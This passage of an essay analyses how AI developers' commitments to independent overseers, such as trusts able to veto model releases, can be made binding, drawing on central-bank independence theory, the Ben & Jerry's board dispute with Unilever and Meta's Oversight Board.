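Gift tax would treat all three transfers as incomplete, because the developer can revoke each one without anyone else's consent. But the veto binds the developer as firmly as an irrevocable one if revoking it costs $100 million, and hardly at all if revoking it costs $10 million.

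If an override costs $60 million, the developer overrides four vetoes in ten and gains an average of $20 million each time after that cost. Its right to override is worth $8 million per veto, compared with $50 million if overriding were free. In *Smith v. Shaughnessy*, the Supreme Court measured a gift by deducting the value of the donor's chance of getting his shares back. By that method, this developer has given away 84% of the power.

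That figure overstates the protection, because the vetoes that fail are the ones that block the most valuable models. If a model's danger is proportional to its value, a veto that holds 60% of the time protects the public from only 36% of the danger.

Real gains are probably spread much less evenly. Suppose the developer would gain $10 million from releasing each of 19 blocked models and $1 billion from releasing the twentieth. A revocation cost of $60 million would then protect 95% of the vetoes, but those vetoes would account for only 16% of the developer's potential gains.

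### A trustee who gives way first

The table assumes a stubborn trustee. Suppose instead that the trustee knows a model is worth $90 million to the developer and that an override would cost $60 million. If the trustee refuses, the developer will override it and release the model with no restrictions. The trustee would do better to allow the release on conditions that cost the developer just under $60 million, such as a delay or a ban on certain uses. The developer will accept, since an override would cost it slightly more.

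The central bank in Geraats's model behaves the same way. It adjusts its policy just enough that the government has no reason to step in. The government never overrides it, but the threat of an override still moves inflation towards the rate the government wants.

A trustee that can bargain achieves far more than one that can only say yes or no. With a revocation cost of $60 million, it could impose conditions costing the developer $42 million on average, out of the $50 million at stake in an average case. With a revocation cost of $10 million, those conditions could cost the developer only $9.5 million on average. But some dangers leave no room for bargaining, such as the release of a model's weights, which are either published or kept secret.

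If trustees give way before they are overridden, a count of overrides is almost useless as evidence. The count would be zero whether revocation cost $10 million, $60 million or $100 million. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would have to know what each trustee had wanted and then dropped.

An override can still happen if the trustee misjudges the developer. Geraats notes that a government might override its central bank if the bank was unsure what the government wanted. OpenAI's directors seem to have made a similar mistake in 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back within five days.

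Her main finding is that secrecy can protect a central bank. The bank in her model can see economic shocks that the government can't, so the government is unsure whether an unwelcome decision reflects the bank's aims or its better information. The government therefore hesitates to interfere in case it makes things worse. An AI trustee lacks this protection because it learns most of what it knows about the models from the developer.

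### If undoing the transfer is cheap

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, doubted that delegation solves anything. A government that wants to create inflation will also want to change its contract with the central bank, so such contracts "merely relocate" the temptation. For AI, this means that a developer eager to release a model will be just as eager to get rid of the body that blocks it. (McCallum also thought that central banks might simply resist the temptation without being tied to anything. A developer might too, but outsiders would have to take that on trust.)

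Jensen's *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (1997) models the appointment of a central banker. If the government can replace the banker freely, the appointment adds no credibility. Making replacement costly improves the results, but it doesn't make the ideal policy credible. In the one-round version of the model, a higher cost reduces excess inflation, but no finite cost eliminates it. A cost of $100 million was enough in the AI example only because no gain could exceed that amount, and nobody knows of such a ceiling for AI models.

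Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, replied to McCallum that political institutions can make rewriting the contract slow or unprofitable, or prevent it. Some companies have rough equivalents. Anthropic's founders apparently need the employees' votes to override its trust, and OpenAI needs the consent of California's attorney general to end its memorandum with him. Without such constraints, McCallum's objection holds, and a developer that appoints a trustee has only made another promise.

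A developer also has a reason to limit what it would lose by revoking a transfer. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, found the same motive in governments that promise to hold their currency at a fixed value. The stronger the commitment, the more a government loses if it later has to abandon it, which is a key reason governments avoid strong commitments.

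### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

The longest test of an overseer with contractual protection is the board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the company an eleven-member board. Nine of the members were independent directors who elected their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could remove one of them.

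Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe how the contracts divided control. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who ran the staff and the website.

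For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 because the board objected.

The board and Unilever split openly over Israel. Avi Zinger, a businessman who had held the Israeli licence since the late 1980s, also sold the ice cream in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2021 the board decided to end those sales, over Unilever's objections. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the board told NBC that it had not agreed to this. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so ending sales in the territories probably meant leaving Israel too.

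At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger and some investors sued. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring to him the rights he needed to run the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks. He no longer needed a licence and could keep selling the ice cream for as long as he liked, so the directors' attempt to stop the sales ended with nobody at Ben & Jerry's able to stop them.

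The board sued Unilever a few days later. To settle, Unilever promised $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's reasonable consent. It later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying Palestinian almonds or supporting the farmers who grow them. These promises are a rare case in which the cost of a revocation can be stated in dollars. They came to at least $25 million, some of which might buy almonds Unilever could use, and Unilever was worth about $150 billion before the dispute.

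In 2024 the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had blocked Mittal's chosen charities, failed to pay the almond farmers and censored the company's statements. Unilever denied the claims. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably in refusing the first set of charities. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, and moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge both changes.

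### The case for an override

Critics of bodies like Anthropic's trust usually expect them to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter think such bodies may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss the members, and a company can't design a bonus for pursuing something as open-ended as the good of humanity. The members may therefore both hurt investors and defeat their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and see it at Ben & Jerry's and in OpenAI's 2023 crisis.

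Their remedy is a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors remove the trustees, and they say Anthropic has one. They expect it to work mostly by deterrence, since trustees who know investors can remove them will avoid provoking those investors. They accept that it also weakens the trustees' power to pursue the mission, but they doubt investors would use it when humanity was really in danger. They think fear of public criticism or government action might hold back even investors who wanted to use it.

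The general case for an override is good, because an overseer can be wrong, and its mistakes may last for years if nobody can correct them. Debelle and Fischer make this argument about central banks in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*. Germany's central bank was famously independent, yet the country generally lost more output in its recessions than the United States did for each point by which inflation fell. An AI trustee could similarly misread a test and block a safe and useful model.

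The evidence from Ben & Jerry's is weaker than it looks. Unilever published disappointing results at around the time of the Israel announcement, so the board can't take the blame for all of the $10 billion. Fried and Reiter also rely on three companies, and only two of those had overseers whom investors couldn't remove. (Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes they discuss.)

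Anthropic's calmer history adds little evidence, because its trust was only about three years old when Fried and Reiter wrote, and the trust's appointees had made up a majority of the board for only about a month. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before its public breakdown, and OpenAI's lasted about four, which makes two breakdowns in roughly 25 years. At that rate, even a company with no override would have about a 78% chance of getting through its first three years without a breakdown.

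Ben & Jerry's is also an odd example of a company without an override. Unilever had no contractual right to remove the directors, but it controlled the chief executive and the money, and within a year it had defeated their decision by selling the business concerned. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws the opposite lesson, that the company's structure left its social mission exposed to a parent that nobody could check. On that reading, the directors needed more protection.

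Both readings fit the facts if the directors misjudged what revocation would cost Unilever. They seem to have thought their contract made an override impossible, when it only made one expensive. An override with a published price might have prevented the fight, because both sides would have known how far the board could go. This is a better argument for a formal override than the damage to Unilever's shares.

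### When the override would matter most

An override in central banking serves a public purpose. In Lohmann's model, the threat of dismissal makes the banker give way in an extreme shock, when a banker who cares too little about lost output would otherwise do the most harm. A developer, by contrast, has the strongest reason to use an override when the blocked model is most valuable. A very capable model may be both valuable and dangerous, so the override could remove the protection in the cases for which the developer set up the trust.

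Fried and Reiter's answer, that investors would hold back if the danger were real, depends on investors recognising the danger. The trustees and the developer would probably be arguing about whether it was real. The trustees might have an ambiguous test result and a bad feeling about it, while the developer had a confident team and a launch date. Investors who sincerely believed the developer would see no reason to hold back, even if the model were dangerous.

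Investors may no longer hold Anthropic's override. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees now hold it, the override does little to protect investors from the trustees, which Fried and Reiter saw as its main purpose.

### Money without authority: Meta's Oversight Board

Unilever could put pressure on the Ben & Jerry's directors by withholding money. Meta gave up much of that power over its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 to an irrevocable trust that pays for the board, and added $150 million in 2022. The trust can spend the money only on the board's work, and Meta can't take it back, so in gift-tax terms the transfer is complete.

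Meta gave away much less authority. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, and it can't amend the charter without the board's agreement. But the board's recommendations on wider policy are only advice. Meta still writes the rules, decides how its software ranks posts, and chooses whether to add money when the trust runs low.

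In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April the board criticised the company for acting hastily and departing from its usual procedure. The board had the money to investigate and publish its criticism, but no power to stop the changes.

Meta's compliance with rulings on single posts is weak evidence of commitment, since the company loses almost nothing by restoring a photograph. Its refusal to be bound on policy is more informative, because it could lose much more by obeying those rulings.

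An AI developer could copy the part that worked by committing the money irrevocably in advance. In the hypothetical audit contract, the developer paid the firm monthly and could stop. If it instead put the full $9 million into an irrevocable trust on the first day, it would save nothing by breaking the contract. If the developer then shut the auditor out, the auditor could still afford to finish its report on what it had already seen, but the money wouldn't restore its access to the building.

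### Who should hold the override

An override should not belong only to people who would profit from the release in dispute. That is a reason not to rely on the founders or most investors to hold it. But if the trustees could veto every change, nobody could remove a corrupt trustee.

One solution is to let stockholders bring a complaint to a court or a second independent panel, which could remove a trustee only for reasons listed in the trust document, such as taking bribes or pursuing a cause outside the trust's purpose. Unilever might have had a case on the second ground, since the contracts tied the Ben & Jerry's board to the company's "historical social mission". The reasons would have to be definite enough to enforce, or the panel could dismiss trustees for being strict.

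Removing a trustee should also leave the trustee's decisions standing. If a block on a model stays in force until new trustees not chosen by the developer have reviewed it, dismissing trustees is a poor way to get the model released. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* proposes a related arrangement for central banks, in which politicians would choose a board of trustees with long terms, and the trustees would choose the policymakers, who could have short terms. A government that wanted to control policy would have to wait years for the trustees' terms to end, but the trustees could soon replace an incompetent policymaker. Anthropic's trust has the same two levels, but its trustees serve for only one year.

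A compulsory delay is useful because it costs the developer more when the blocked model is worth more, whereas legal fees stay much the same whatever the model is worth. Suppose a blocked model loses 10% of its remaining value each month as competitors catch up. After six months it retains about 53% of its value. Even a $100 million model would then be worth only $53 million, less than the $60 million revocation cost in the earlier example, so the developer would never override the veto. The developer would still override the veto on the $1 billion model, but the delay would add $469 million to the cost of doing so and give regulators half a year to act.

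Who votes matters more than how large a majority is required. An 85% requirement is a weak check if all the voters would gain from the release, and a simple majority may be a strong one if they would lose by it. If employees vote, the ballot should be secret, because the people asking for the override also decide on their promotions.

The developer should publish the terms of the override before anyone wants to use it, and announce any attempt when it begins. Because trustees tend to concede early, they should also report what they asked for and what they accepted, leaving out details that would help someone misuse a model. Trustees might also benefit from being open about their aims. In Geraats's model, a central bank has more freedom when the government knows the bank's aims, although earlier work with different assumptions found the opposite.

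These terms would sometimes hurt a developer badly for no benefit, because a mistaken trustee could hold up a harmless model for six months. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to accept overseers they can't remove. They also point out that if only one or two do, competitors will rush to take whatever the overseers make those companies give up.
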